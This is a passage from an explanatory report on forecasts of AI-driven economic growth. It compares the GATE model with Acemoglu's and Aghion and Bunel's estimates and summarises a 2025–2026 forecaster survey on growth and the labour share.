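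Several of the model's assumptions make this acceleration more likely. One is that full automation is always possible with enough compute. Another is that digital workers need no bodies, so an AI plumber costs only the compute to run it. By default, people who lose their work to AI also move to other tasks at once. An imaginary planner makes the investment decisions, knowing in advance how automation will unfold and aiming to make people as well off as possible over time. Users can make the planner uncertain or have it undervalue research, and both changes reduce investment. Holding total factor productivity (TFP) constant makes acceleration less likely, because AI that sped up research in general would add to growth.

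The model is therefore useful for working out what a view about AI implies for growth, but it cannot show whether AI will be able to do every task.

### Why Acemoglu expects a small gain

Daron Acemoglu came to a very different conclusion in 2024. As Karger and colleagues report, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which comes to about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation is:

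rise in TFP = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving

If AI saves 14% of the cost of tasks that make up 5% of GDP, the economy can produce the same output with 0.7% fewer resources. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, found a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The inputs in the next table are illustrative round numbers that reproduce these results.

| Result | Share of GDP affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
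|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, low | 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, high | 40% | 33% | 13% | 1.3 points |

Acemoglu thinks that most tasks AI could affect have little value or are too hard to automate reliably. Aghion and Bunel start from estimates of what GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could do with the help of other software. Their result depends on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks firms can automate profitably. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the search for new ideas.

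The method can also give a large estimate. Suppose AI cut the cost of all human work, about two thirds of GDP, by 90%. The cost of producing today's output would fall by 60%, so the same resources could produce two and a half times as much. Spread over ten years, that would add almost 10 percentage points to annual growth, even before the economy built any more machines.

The gap between Acemoglu's estimate and *GATE* therefore comes mainly from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu considers the near-term effects of AI similar to 2024's, whereas in *GATE*, Epoch AI's model, AI improves until it can do every task. AI has improved so much since 2024 that estimates based on GPT-4 probably understate how many tasks are affected, though slow adoption could still keep the gain small for some years.

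### What forecasters expect

In 2021 Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated a 50% chance by 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100, of AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. Davidson found no strong reason in economics to reject such estimates. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of growth above 30% a year this century at 30%, if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. Davidson also thought growth might stagnate, because a slower-growing population would supply fewer researchers.

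Experts in an earlier survey that Davidson cites were far more cautious. On average they expected output per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey did not mention advanced AI or ask about extreme outcomes.

Karger and colleagues asked about AI directly between October 2025 and February 2026. Their sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and about 400 members of the public. Participants forecast American GDP growth overall and in three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

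The table shows median forecasts of average annual growth. The last column gives the rate that the typical participant thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding.

| Group | 2045–2049, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
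| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

No group's median forecast comes close to explosive growth, even in the rapid scenario. Economists also expect the labour share to fall only moderately, from 55% in 2025 to 50% in 2050, or to 45% if AI progresses rapidly. AI experts expect 40% in that case.

Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, so the results may not represent the wider professions. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards them.

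### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in economists' forecasts into parts. For GDP growth in 2025–2029, they found:

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
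|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario | 16% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Leaving out each economist's own uncertainty, about 98% of the disagreement among economists concerns the economic effects of a given scenario. The share is almost the same for growth in the late 2040s. The results of a later survey, in February 2026, are consistent with this. Its participants thought rapid AI progress more likely, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

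This probably understates the role of AI capability. The scenarios are broad, so two economists who both imagine rapid progress may have AI systems with different abilities in mind. The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030. If one economist expects AI to keep improving quickly until 2050 and another expects it to stall, their disagreement about AI would be counted as a disagreement about economics.

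Even so, doubts about AI alone do not easily explain economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario. If AI and robots could do 80% of all tasks in unlimited amounts and people moved to the rest, output would eventually be about ten times as large, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Yet Karger and colleagues calculate that American GDP in 2050 would be only 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in economists' overall forecast. Economists who accept the scenario as described must therefore expect slow adoption, shortages of energy and equipment, or political resistance to hold back most of the possible gain for at least twenty years.
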